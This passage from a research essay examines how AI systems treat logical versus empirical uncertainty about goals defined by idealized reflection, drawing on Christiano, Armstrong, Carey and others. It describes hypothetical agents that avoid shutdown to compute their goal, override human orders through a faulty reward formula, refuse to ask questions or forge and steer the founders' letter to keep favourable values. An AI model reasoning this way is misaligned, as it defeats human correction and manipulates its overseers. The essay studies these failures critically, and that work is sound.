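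People often pursue goals this way. The head of a company who wants to maximize profit learns roughly what a new machine or a loyal customer is worth and decides on that basis, without calculating the company's total profit under every possible decision.

Christiano's argument about torture assumes that the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can. People can predict that H would object to torture, so under this assumption the AI can predict it too. One reader of the essay challenged the assumption with an example from cryptography.

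A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Calculating the code takes a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from it. If the code has 256 bits, finding a file that produces it by random guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77.

Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition of H with the data's code, and add a first step that tries every possible file until it finds the one with that code. If the code is long enough that no other file shares it, U is exactly the same number as before. The designers still know that torture is probably bad according to U, because they know whose brain the code stands for. An AI that has only the definition can't work this out, because it can't recover the data. So the AI can't carry out all the reasoning that people can, even though it has the complete definition of its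 goal.

The example shows that some of people's confidence about U comes from knowing how the definition was made rather than from its mathematics. Christiano proposed a fallback for an AI that can't reproduce human reasoning. If the AI recognizes that people are good at predicting other people, it can use their methods or ask them.

The reader doubted both options. To borrow people's methods, the AI would first need a usable model of a person, which seemed implausible given the computing power it was likely to start with. It also wasn't clear what the AI would ask people. They can't define "torture" in the formal terms of the goal, so their answers might not connect with anything the AI cares about.

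The first doubt is less plausible now than when it was raised. The assistants built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues already simulate how a user would answer a question, using a language model and no brain data. An AI can evidently learn to predict people's opinions of torture long before it can simulate a brain.

The second doubt is stronger. To treat people's answers as evidence about U, the AI needs a reason to expect that they will match what H would conclude. In the version with the code, observation could give it part of what it needs. If it found the brain data on a hard disk in the laboratory, it could calculate the file's code and, if the code matched, be practically certain that this was the missing input. Although the question is a logical one, an hour's search of the laboratory would help answer it more than any feasible amount of thought.

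The AI would then be back to the original definition. It would still have to recognize that the brute-force search yields a model of the person in the scanner, and that the person's opinions are therefore evidence about U. Christiano hoped that the AI would need only this recognition. An AI as smart as people would have to understand roughly what the definition does, perhaps by realizing that it can watch people or ask them.

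This assumes that the definition works for the reasons people think it does. The search might instead find a model that reproduces every recording but behaves differently from the person once it is alone with an unlimited computer. People would sincerely testify that H would reject torture, the AI would believe them, and both would be wrong about U. Christiano was also unsure whether an AI could safely draw mathematical conclusions from what it observes in the world, and thought the question needed more work.

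### When somebody carries out the reflection

The argument for logical uncertainty is only as good as its premises, and designers can choose goals for which some of them fail.

Suppose the founders are still alive and agree to deliberate for ten years and then write down a purpose. The system's goal is to serve that purpose, whatever it turns out to be, and the system can learn it by waiting for them to write it down. Even unlimited thought about the founders' brains might not reveal their decision in advance, because it may depend on whom they meet, what they read and whether they fall ill. The system's uncertainty is therefore empirical, even though the decision it needs to observe hasn't been made yet.

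An intermediate case comes from a participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay, who proposed an AI that actually runs a program containing simulated researchers for a fixed number of steps and then hands over control to whatever they have produced. If the program takes no outside input, its result is both a future event in the computer and the output of a fixed computation. The AI can learn the result by watching the program run, as the charity's system learns from the calculator's display, but it could also work out the result by reasoning.

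Running the program requires enough computing power to simulate people, and Christiano's definition was meant for an AI that doesn't have this. Another participant found the whole approach overly elaborate and argued that people who want to know what a community of hypothetical researchers would conclude may as well do the research themselves. That is sensible when there is time, and it turns a logical question into an empirical one. But real people can deliberate for only so long, and they may make worse decisions than a wiser, longer-lived community would. A designer who wants an AI to act this decade on the conclusions of a thousand years of thought therefore has to rely on a hypothetical process.

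The premise about the amount of computation required also depends on the choice of F. If simulating one person took 10^15 operations per second, simulating a thousand years of that person's thought would take about 3 × 10^25 operations. The largest training runs for AI models already use more than that. So a modest F, which starts from a finished model of one person and doesn't give that person an unlimited computer, might be feasible to run. U is infeasible to compute because of what Christiano's definition adds, particularly the brute-force search and the calculations that H may request.

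A theoretically efficient algorithm for F might not help because, like the new 3SUM algorithm, it could have constant factors so large that nobody would ever finish running it on *d*, the one input that matters.

### When the procedure is incomplete

The uncertainty is purely logical only if F is completely specified. Suppose the deed specifies only "after long reflection", and the system has run two versions of the procedure. The founders favour hospitals after ten simulated years and schools after a thousand. The system knows everything about the founders and knows both results, but it still doesn't know what to build, because the deed doesn't specify how long the reflection should last.

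Neither of the two earlier tests settles the matter. If the founders had a definite length of time in mind, the system is missing a fact about them, which it might find in a diary. If they never thought about it, a complete description of the world contains no answer, and the system can't work one out by thinking because the definition doesn't imply one.

*On the limits of idealized values* discusses this problem for individuals. It examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it under ideal conditions. People can imagine many processes of idealization and many hypothetical versions of themselves, and can choose how much authority to give each one. The essay concludes that a person can't spend forever trying to approximate the self they would become, because hypothetical selves have authority over a person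 only if that person chooses to give it to them.

If this is right, picking F is partly a decision. The charity's system could give each version of the procedure a weight of 0.5 and put clinics in schools. But these weights would differ from the 0.8 and 0.4 in the scan example, where the system could be right or wrong about what F outputs. Here, there may be no right answer, so somebody has to choose the weights, and more computing power wouldn't improve them.

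The same applies to smaller gaps. If F simulates people who make random choices, and the definition doesn't say how to generate the random numbers, F has no single output, only a range of possible outputs with probabilities attached. A designer can close this gap by including a fixed list of random digits, but a different list might lead to a different answer. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that the process it describes could be chaotic, with H's early decisions about the environment affecting everything that followed. Chaos alone would leave the output determined, but it would make the output harder to predict and raise the question of whether anyone should defer to an answer that depends on such details.

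Designers could try to leave some of the open questions to the reflection itself. Christiano proposes this in *Indirect decision theory*. Besides a utility function, an agent that maximizes expected utility needs a set of possible worlds, probabilities for them and a rule for how its actions affect them, and philosophers disagree about all of this. Christiano starts from the usual definition of an idealized goal:

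U(*w*) = how good I would judge world *w* to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

He then replaces the world with an action:

U′(*a*) = how good I would judge action *a* to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The agent takes the action with the highest expected U′. Its designers don't need to choose a decision theory beforehand, because the people doing the reflecting can work one out and judge the action by it. In the charity's case, the system would estimate how good the founders would judge building a hospital to be after reflecting on everything relevant, instead of trying to determine which purpose is correct and then comparing buildings by its own methods.

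This requires the reflecting people to understand what the action would lead to. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious burden, because they need to be only as wise as the AI. Suppose a river will flood the hospital in twenty years. If the AI can't foresee the flood, it can't predict that the founders would object on those grounds, so their knowledge of the flood would make no difference to its choice. He also thinks that judging actions may be easier than judging whole worlds, which are vast and might require people to think for so long that they change greatly.

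The proposal enlarges the agent's logical uncertainty, since the correct decision theory becomes another consequence of F and *d*. Christiano expects the agent to behave sensibly while it remains unsure what people would conclude, but the agent still needs working probabilities today to estimate U′. He concedes that the proposal doesn't avoid this practical problem. It only saves the designers from committing to one philosophical answer. He is also unsure whether future systems will choose actions by comparing expected values one at a time. If they don't, replacing U with U′ might not be so simple. The proposal also can't help with the choice of F, because the agent needs some definition of idealized reflection before it can predict the result.

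### Reflection by less remote people

Even with F completely specified, the people in Christiano's 2012 definition would be in a very strange position. Readers asked whether someone shut away to answer a moral question might go mad, answer out of spite or put the work off forever to enjoy simulated pleasures. Christiano thought an unlimited computer would make the confinement much more bearable, but he pointed out that a person who found an apparently infinitely powerful computer would soon realize the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's actual values are partly selfish, the simulated people might also decide to favour themselves over the living.

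These objections to F as a standard are also reasons why F is harder to predict. An AI can learn from watching people how they argue, change their minds and give in to temptation. It has never seen anyone do these things alone with unlimited computing power, so its experience is a poor guide to what H would enter.

Christiano took a different approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. It also considers uses for such answers, including defining a utility function.

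In this version, a person today can leave the judgment of a distant outcome to a slightly later and better-informed person in some possible future, who can pass it on again. Eventually the chain reaches someone whose judgment determines how good the outcome is. All these people live in something like the real world, and an AI protects them while they think. The definition doesn't begin with purely hypothetical people, though people in the chain can still ask a computer about them.

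In a later exchange about the report, Christiano explained that the 2012 definition aimed for precision by giving code that would produce the utility if it ran for an extremely long time. His main worry was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, as the reader with the hash example had warned. He also worried that people so unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. The new definition uses only everyday predictions about people and the predictions about the future that any power-seeking system would need, all of which should be easy for a powerful AI.

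His earlier piece *Learning and logic* said that methods for assigning probabilities to logical sentences lagged far behind supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. It argued that logic is good for stating a problem but often a terrible way to represent it internally. For example, someone who learns a few facts about the order of X, Y and Z should picture them on a line rather than list every inequality. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, as the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis shows, so the gap is probably smaller now. But the refutation came with a proof that Lean could check, and nobody can expect such a proof about H.

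The revised definition still leaves logical uncertainty. Most of the possible futures in it never happen, so nobody will observe what the people in them say. Even a system that knew everything about the present and about how people develop would have a great deal to calculate. The revision does improve the evidence, because a system that predicts people's behavior every day gets constant feedback on similar predictions, but none on predictions about people with infinite computers.

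That advantage depends on the people in the chain being realistic. In the same exchange, a questioner pointed out that the chain might lead to someone in a very improbable future. An AI seeking power has no need to predict improbable futures well, so it might be bad at predicting this person. Christiano replied that he wanted each person in the chain to be very similar to people who would actually exist, and ideally unable to tell the difference. He added that the AI would reason about them only abstractly and couldn't predict their individual statements.

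Christiano acknowledged a harder problem. The definition is supposed to make the AI prefer a different future if the people at the end of a chain conclude that the AI put them in a bad position. But wiser people may notice that something in their past was bad and not report it, because reporting it would mean that their world never comes about. Christiano didn't know how to handle this, though he thought other approaches to defining values suffered from it even more.

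### Leake's and Ku's proposals

Some researchers have continued to seek a completely formal definition. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval replaces the brain scan with two files. A person receives a question in one file, has a fixed interval, such as a day or a week, to think about it, and writes an answer in the other. The definition locates both files in a mathematical model of the world and specifies what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else.

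A new question can include the answer to an earlier one, so a long chain of short intervals can replace one long reflection. The person actually has to work for only one interval. The rest of the chain is hypothetical, and the AI must estimate what it would produce.

This definition leaves the AI with both empirical and logical uncertainty. It may not know which model of the world is correct or where the files are in that model, and observation can help with that. Even with the right model, it would have to predict a person's replies to questions that nobody ever asked. Each interval is familiar, since people often spend days answering questions, but small prediction errors can accumulate along the chain. If the AI had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would get through a hundred steps without one only about 37% of the time.

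June Ku, who works on the foundations of ethics, wrote a definition in computer code, called MetaEthical.AI. It assumes unlimited computation and takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The code separates *d* from F cleanly because all the empirical uncertainty is about the inputs, and everything the program does with them is a matter of logic.

For each brain, the program searches for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal workings and explains its behaviour simply and coherently. It also identifies the standards by which the person decides what to value or how to decide. It then simulates many ways the brain might continue and combines the resulting values, giving more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards and are less distorted by noise, bias or mere association.

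Ku considers this an improvement on Christiano's 2012 approach, which simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, or strange circumstances might slowly drive them insane. Ku would rather identify the process of good moral reasoning and extrapolate only that. But this definition relies on a more specific theory of good moral reasoning, and if that theory is wrong, even a correct prediction of the program's output would be a bad goal.

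Most of the program is computable, though Ku says its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The one exception Ku knows of is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, which no algorithm can calculate in every case. Ku would replace it with a finite approximation, which would make the definition a fixed computation. But someone would have to choose the approximation, and different choices could give different values.

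The code is hard to test on an ordinary machine because it is written for an infinitely powerful computer, which is also why an AI would be unsure of its output. Ku estimated that about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, mostly the simpler ones, and expected the untested parts to contain many bugs, though probably minor ones. The formal definition makes any bugs part of the goal. If an AI that took the code as its goal predicted a strange output, it would therefore have to consider whether its prediction was wrong or whether its designers had left a bug that really would produce that output.

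Ku doesn't expect any real system to run the program. A scaled-down version would use approximations and rules of thumb to make its best guess from all kinds of data about people, without needing a brain scan. Ku still thinks the exact definition matters, because the AI needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. The definition determines how accurate a guess is, but someone would have to run the program to measure the error directly.

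## What goes wrong when the two kinds are confused

Most value-learning designs treat the correct utility function as a missing fact about people. That works for a goal written in a sealed letter, but not for one like F(*d*), which a system may not know even after a perfect scan of the founders. Designers who overlook this may build a system that becomes certain without good reason or stops thinking too soon. If they instead treat the goal as only a calculation, the system may ignore new evidence about people.

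### Certainty without grounds

Suppose designers build Dewey's value learner on the assumption that standard probability theory can represent any doubt about a goal. They have to give it a probability that hospitals are the correct purpose. Because the system has read the whole deed, the theory allows only 1 or 0, and the designers don't know which.

They could guess that F outputs 1, in which case the system values a hospital at 10 and builds one. But if their guess is no better than a coin toss, the hospital's expected value is only 5, less than the 6 the system would get from clinics. The system can't discover the problem either, because if the calculator that runs F overnight displayed a 0, the system would infer that the calculator was broken.

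The designers could instead pretend that F's output is a hidden fact about the founders, and invent a likelihood that connects it to something the system can observe. Suppose they decide that each founder will independently favour hospitals in an interview with probability 0.7 if F outputs 1 and 0.3 if F outputs 0. The system interviews 100 founders, and 60 favour hospitals while 40 favour schools. Each answer for hospitals multiplies the odds that F outputs 1 by 7/3, and each answer for schools divides them by 7/3, so the odds go from even to (7/3)^20, or about 23 million to one.

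The interviews show only what the founders think today, though. If long reflection would overturn the majority's present view 40% of the time, no number of interviews can justify a probability above 0.6. At 0.6, a hospital has an expected value of 6, no better than the clinics, but the system is now practically certain that a hospital is worth 10.

Garber's method would permit such a model, but it doesn't supply the 0.7. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, Bayesian testing requires a probability for each observation under every hypothesis. These probabilities are easy to give for the hypothesis "The founders wrote 'hospitals' in the letter". For "F outputs 1", someone must first work out how F treats the opinions that people hold today, which is another question about the computation. Inventing the 0.7 makes that question easy to overlook.

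Mistakes in the likelihood can do harm even when the goal is an ordinary fact. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies systems that infer a reward function from behaviour. Their designers have to assume how much people discount future rewards and how actions change the world. Under nearly all models of behaviour, an error in either assumption can lead the system to infer a reward that favours different actions from the true one. This result is about exact agreement, and a slightly wrong assumption would presumably do only slight harm. With F, however, nobody has watched a thousand-year reflection, so the designers can't tell how wrong their assumption is.

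A more honest approach is to give up some of the axioms of probability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, argues that we shouldn't expect a computer with limited resources to assign probabilities that obey all the usual laws. Critch and Krueger knew of no satisfactory set of axioms to replace them. Designers who take this approach still need a standard, such as logical induction, for judging a probability like 0.5.

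### Stopping when the observations run out

A different design lets the system be unsure of F's output but assumes that only observations can reduce its uncertainty. Recent assistance games have this structure. In the models by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac and by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person knows the goal from the start, a sensible assumption when the task is stacking blocks. But nobody knows what the founders would conclude after a thousand years, and neither model lets the robot get closer to the answer by thinking.

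In the example with the two possible records of the founders, a system like this scans them, gets 7.4 on average and stops, although also running F would raise the average to 10. If the scan finds *d*1, the system behaves from then on as if its utility function were certainly 0.8·U1 + 0.2·U2. It treats F's output like the coin in the destroyed box, even though it could still run F.

This leads to strange choices. Suppose another machine could run F on the true record and display the output with perfect reliability. The system would count the display as an observation. After deciding to scan the founders, it would give up as much as 2.6 units of utility to see the display, but nothing to run the same program on its own processor.

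London and Mohseni (2025) show in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that thinking about values can have a guaranteed benefit, much as free observations do under Good's theorem. They consider an agent that starts with a coarse description of its options and can examine them in more detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Both see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

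London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. They assume that the agent's present value for an option equals the value it expects to assign after reflection, and that the agent thinks finer versions of the option might differ in value. Suppose the system values the charity's clinics at 6 and hasn't yet noticed that they could be of two kinds, one worth 8 and the other 4. If it stops to think, it can choose the better kind. This isn't quite the same as running F, which reveals an answer that was already fixed instead of drawing new distinctions. But a system that learns only from observations does neither, so it loses the benefits of both.

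The assumption that only observations count also appears in the debate about fully updated deference, the problem of an agent that has nothing left to learn from people. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can learn about its objective only from what the person does with the switch.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell both describe learning mainly as observation. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI updates on what it observes until looking for more "observables entangled with the utility function" is no longer worthwhile, then maximizes the average. Russell replies that before that point the AI will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, makes the assumption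 explicit. According to its summary of the problem, an agent with a perfect description of the universe would have finished learning people's true utility function, because the description contains that function somewhere.

That is the lookup test, and F's output fails it, so an agent with such a description would have no reason to start averaging yet. Russell's own analogy in the exchange illustrates the gap. He defends value learning by comparing it to writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing the algorithm is real progress, but the person who wrote it still doesn't know the root.

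Yudkowsky's conclusion about deference mostly survives this correction, because an agent that can reason has another way to manage without people. Suppose the scan has found *d*1, so a hospital is worth 8. The system could instead let people switch it off and choose the building themselves. If they would choose correctly with probability *q*, this is worth 10*q*, so the system accepts being switched off if *q* is above 0.8. But if it could avoid being switched off and run F, it would get 10, ignoring the resources this takes, and so would defer only to people who never make mistakes. If F takes too long to run, people stay useful while they know something about F that the system hasn't worked out, like the designers who know whose brain data a code stands for. Even then, a system that expects to catch up with them has a reason to stay switched on until it does. False certainty is worse still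 because, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to a fallible person, even if its certainty is mistaken.

### One answer treated as a hundred coin tosses

An obvious fix for a system that ignores its own thinking is to treat each computation as an experiment whose result the system will observe. Russell and Eric Wefald did this in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. According to Critch and Krueger, Russell and Wefald acknowledged that their results had only a heuristic basis, because they treated computations as random experiments even when the outcomes were completely deterministic. This approach gives a system a reason to think, but it can also lead the system to treat a fixed output as something that varies from one trial to the next.

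Suppose the charity plans 100 hospitals. Each one succeeds if F outputs 1 and fails otherwise, and the system gives this a probability of 0.6. Fewer than 30 successes would be a disaster. If the system treats each hospital as a separate draw, the probability of disaster is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(100−*k*), summing over *k* = 0, 1, ..., 29,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* hospitals succeed. The total is less than one in a billion. But F has only one output, so either all the hospitals succeed or all of them fail, and the probability of disaster is 0.4.

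| Prediction | If each hospital is a separate draw | If all depend on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 60 | 60 |
| The first hospital fails | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The first two both fail | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| The second succeeds, given that the first failed | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fewer than 30 succeed | Below one in a billion | 0.4 |

The system could avoid the disaster by building 50 hospitals and 50 schools, since 50 of the buildings would then succeed whatever F outputs. But if it treats the buildings as separate draws, it sees almost no risk in building 100 hospitals, so it chooses that plan because it averages 60 successes instead of 50.

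*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example about recommending films. A system recommends two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The first film is almost certain to please the first type and displease the second, and the second film does the reverse. The third has a 73% chance of pleasing the first type and a 50% chance of pleasing the second, and the fourth has the reverse. If the system judges the films one at a time, the last two look better, because each has about a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer, compared with 50% for each of the first two. But a viewer of either type has a 13.5% chance of disliking both of the last two, while the first two are almost certain to include one the viewer enjoys.

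The mistake also stops a system from learning from its failures. In another example, a gambler chooses repeatedly among several slot machines. All but one pay out half the time at random. The last machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The gambler should try the last machine first, then stay with it if it pays and leave it otherwise. Over 100 rounds, this strategy wins 74.75 times on average, compared with 50 for playing only the other machines. A gambler who knows only that every machine has a 50% chance of paying out on the next round has no reason to start with the last one.

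If the charity could see whether its first hospital had succeeded, it could build one and decide about the other 99 afterwards. This might work if success depended on an engineering formula that nobody had checked. But when the goal is defined by a thousand years of hypothetical reflection, nobody can tell from looking at a hospital whether the founders would have approved of it, so the system has to learn about F in some other way.

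Treating a fixed output as random can make a system overconfident about F. Suppose the system has a quick, deterministic program that guesses F's output correctly about 80% of the time. It runs the program ten times on the same input and gets the answer 1 every time. The program always gives the same answer for the same input, so the last nine runs add no evidence, and the odds that F outputs 1 should rise from even to only 4 to 1. If the system treated the runs as ten independent guesses, it would put the odds at 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

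Critch and Krueger describe the mistake as "the fallacy of treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events". They say that logical inductors avoid it, whereas earlier models of limited reasoners tended to treat uncertainty as randomness. They add that many later attempts at a theory, including one by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in 2011, still have the agent use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations.

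Only part of this practice is a fallacy. Assigning a probability of 0.6 to F's output is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and logical inductors do the same. The error is making a new random draw of the output for each hospital. In a logical inductor's market, "F outputs 1" is one sentence with one price. Once the deductive process has proved that each hospital succeeds exactly when F outputs 1, all 100 succeed or all 100 fail in every plausible world. Traders can then profit from any lasting gap between the prices of "fewer than 30 succeed" and "F outputs 0", so the two prices are guaranteed to converge, but only in the long run.

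The same error can occur without logical uncertainty. If the 100 hospitals depended on one sealed letter, the probability of disaster would also be 0.4. Engineers have long separated chance, such as variation in the strength of steel beams, from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the beams' average strength. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) find in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers still often mix the two in their calculations, although the theory is well understood.

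The mistake may be easier to make with computations because their probabilities can come from rates. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists as one mark of good reasoning that, without better information, a reasoner should give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. If six in ten programs like F output 1, the claim that F outputs 1 gets a probability of 0.6. That rate is across different programs, so it doesn't mean that F will output 1 on six runs out of ten.

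Designers can check for the error by asking the system how likely it is that two hospitals both fail. The system gives 0.16 if it treats them as separate draws and 0.4 if it accounts for the answer they share. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to image recognition. When a network is undecided between two labels for a picture, the picture may be ambiguous, or the network may have seen too few examples. The network's prediction for a single label is the same in both cases, but its joint prediction for two labels of the same picture can differ.

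### Data treated as beyond doubt

Someone who has learned that F is a fixed computation may mistakenly treat the whole goal as a constant that the system only has to calculate. This assumes that the data *d* are correct. Suppose the designers scan the founders, obtain the record *d*1, and write it into the goal. The system calculates that F(*d*1) = 1, values a hospital at 10, and treats the question as settled.

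In fact there is a 0.3 probability that the scanner made an error and the true record is *d*2, for which F outputs 0. The hospital is therefore worth 7. Then the system finds letters by the founders that don't sound like the people in the scan. Such letters have a probability of 0.1 if *d*1 is the true record and 0.6 if *d*2 is, so

P(*d*1 | letters) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28.

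A hospital is now worth 2.8 and a school 7.2. After reading the letters, a system whose goal refers to the true record would switch to the school, but the system whose goal contains the file still builds the hospital.

That system makes no mistake by its own standard, because its goal is "F applied to this file" and the letters don't change what F outputs for the file. The designers made the mistake of giving it that goal when they wanted "F applied to an accurate record of the founders". *Learning values, or defining them?* compares defining values by a procedure to defining victory in a game as whatever the official result says. If the referee hides a breach of the rules, the official winner has still won by definition, and people have to decide whether they can accept that. Christiano's 2012 definition of U carries this risk because it includes the brain recordings. If a recording is faulty,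 an AI that calculates U perfectly will pursue a faulty goal.

Designers may have reasons to fix the file, such as preventing the system from changing its goal by changing people, but they should recognize that they are then relying on the scan being accurate. The alternative is to assign a probability to each possible record and calculate or estimate F's output for each.

Doubt about *d* doesn't protect a system against an error in F. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot learns a person's hidden parameter θ but has the wrong formula for turning θ into reward. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and the other is always worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the first action's worth as 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever the person orders,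 because the result is either 2 or 54, and both are greater than 1.

If θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the average outcome. Even with the best possible outcomes in all other cases, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05. Learning the correct value of θ wouldn't help the faulty robot, because the error is in a formula it has no doubts about. The person's orders affect only its beliefs about θ.

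Designers could make the robot unsure of the formula as well, but they would need another formula to describe that doubt. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that people want an AI that allows for its formula being wrong without treating this as just one more uncertainty to add to the sum, but nobody has shown how to specify that.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In an exchange reported by Astral Codex Ten, Russell says that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true one a prior probability of zero. He adds that people would probably still do much better with an AI whose goal gave them 99.9% of the utility they could have had than they could do alone. Yudkowsky expects any rule people now know how to state to end up far from their true values. They disagree about how good a definition people can write, and separating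 logical from empirical uncertainty doesn't settle that.

### When only the probabilities matter

Someone could defend ignoring the distinction by arguing that a choice depends only on probabilities and utilities. If the system gives hospitals a probability of 0.5 and has to choose a building now, clinics are best whether the 0.5 comes from an unread letter or an unfinished program. On this view, the distinction is useless to the system if it never changes a choice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes a similar attitude to the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge, arguing that reasoning about uncertainty should start with the decision at hand and be grounded in actions and their consequences.

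Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike does no harm in a single choice if the system already has sensible probabilities and can't gather more evidence or think further. The same holds for many choices made at once if the total payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. Suppose a charity has 100 hospitals, each with a 0.6 chance of success. If it cares only about the average number of successes, it expects 60 whether or not the hospitals' outcomes are correlated. If it also wants to avoid having fewer than 30 successes, it needs the probability of that event, which the 0.6 for each hospital doesn't determine.

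Wen and colleagues prove a more exact version. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a system picks the best act according to its predictions. Its expected loss, compared with choosing by perfect inference from the same data, is at most √(2*D*), where *D* measures how far its predictions are from the perfect ones. If *D* is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. The system has to predict jointly all the outcomes that affect the reward, which in the charity's disaster means all 100 hospitals.

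This guarantee is much weaker for F, because a reasoner that drew perfect inferences from the deed would already know F's output. If F outputs 1 and the system gives that a probability of 0.6, *D* is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The limit on the loss is then about 1.01, which excludes no possible loss when rewards can't differ by more than 1. The system may still be choosing as well as its computing power allows, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

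A defender could extend the argument to repeated choices by counting "scan the founders" and "run F" as acts and putting their possible results in one large table of joint probabilities. With that table, a system could choose correctly without knowing which uncertainties were logical. But the designers have to build the table first, and under standard probability theory they can't enter 0.6 for F's output. They also have to know that a perfect scan can show which record is true but not what F outputs on it, and that running F on a record can't show whether that record is true.

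## Whether the agent can influence the answer it is uncertain about

A table of joint probabilities assumes that the charity's system can only find out the correct goal, but sometimes the system can also change it. Suppose the founders are alive, haven't chosen a purpose yet, and will write their choice in a letter next month. The system's goal is to serve the purpose they choose. If hospitals are much easier to build well than schools, the system can raise its score by persuading the founders to choose hospitals.

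The system could interfere in three ways. It could persuade the founders, which would change the fact that determines its goal. It could forge their letter, which would change only the evidence about that fact. Or it could read only the arguments that favour hospitals, which would change its own estimate without affecting the founders or the letter.

A well-designed system has little reason to forge the letter, because it would learn nothing about the founders from a letter it wrote itself. But if the designers define the goal as "whatever purpose the letter names", the letter determines the goal rather than providing evidence about it, so the system can benefit from forging it.

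### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents whose present values lead them to manipulate the process that will give them their later values. An agent that learns by asking questions could do this subtly by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using a leading question. In the trolley problem, people react differently to diverting a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalize from people's answers could ask about whichever case gives the answer it wants.

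Armstrong's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. It already knows they would answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5, and causing three deaths has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent doesn't ask because 1.5 is higher than 1.

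This agent follows Dewey's rule and judges each future by the beliefs it would hold there, so it doesn't have the flaw that made the sandwich drone avoid the phone. Its fault is that even when it can foresee the answer, it keeps its probability at 0.5 until it hears it. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure somebody told it "cake".

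With an ordinary fact, a Bayesian reasoner can't be in this position. For any hypothesis *h* and possible observation *o*,

P(*h* | *o*) × P(*o*) + P(*h* | not *o*) × P(not *o*) = P(*h*).

The left side is the average of the probabilities that the reasoner might have after looking. In the example of the ambulance on the deed's cover, the probability of hospitals rises to 2/3 with probability 0.6 and falls to 1/4 with probability 0.4, and the average is 0.5, where it started. Armstrong asks for the same balance in an agent's beliefs about its values, and calls it "conservation of expected ethics":

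E[P(*U* is correct | *a*)] = P(*U* is correct), for every candidate *U* and every action *a*.

The agent in the example violates this condition, because asking is certain to move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 1.

The condition still isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. At even odds it makes three of the easy thing, worth 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to tell it whether the correct thing is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear "the hard one". If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it refuses to listen. Yet listening would have left the average probability of each candidate at 0.5. Armstrong's full condition therefore demands balance given any fact, such as "cakes are easy":

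E[P(*U* is correct | fact, *a*)] = P(*U* is correct | fact).

He offers no general method for building an agent that meets it, and he isn't sure that a condition this strict would be useful.

His alternative is to compensate the agent for changing its values. When it switches from U1 to U2, its new score is U2, minus what it expected to get from U2 after switching, plus what it would have expected from U1 without the switch. If it expects 6 from staying with U1 and 9 from U2 after switching, its new score is U2 minus 9 plus 6. It expects 6 either way, so it gains nothing by hurrying or blocking the switch. But such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It might also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build helpers that lack it.

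### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that apply to any agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions *R* at the end of each complete history *h*.

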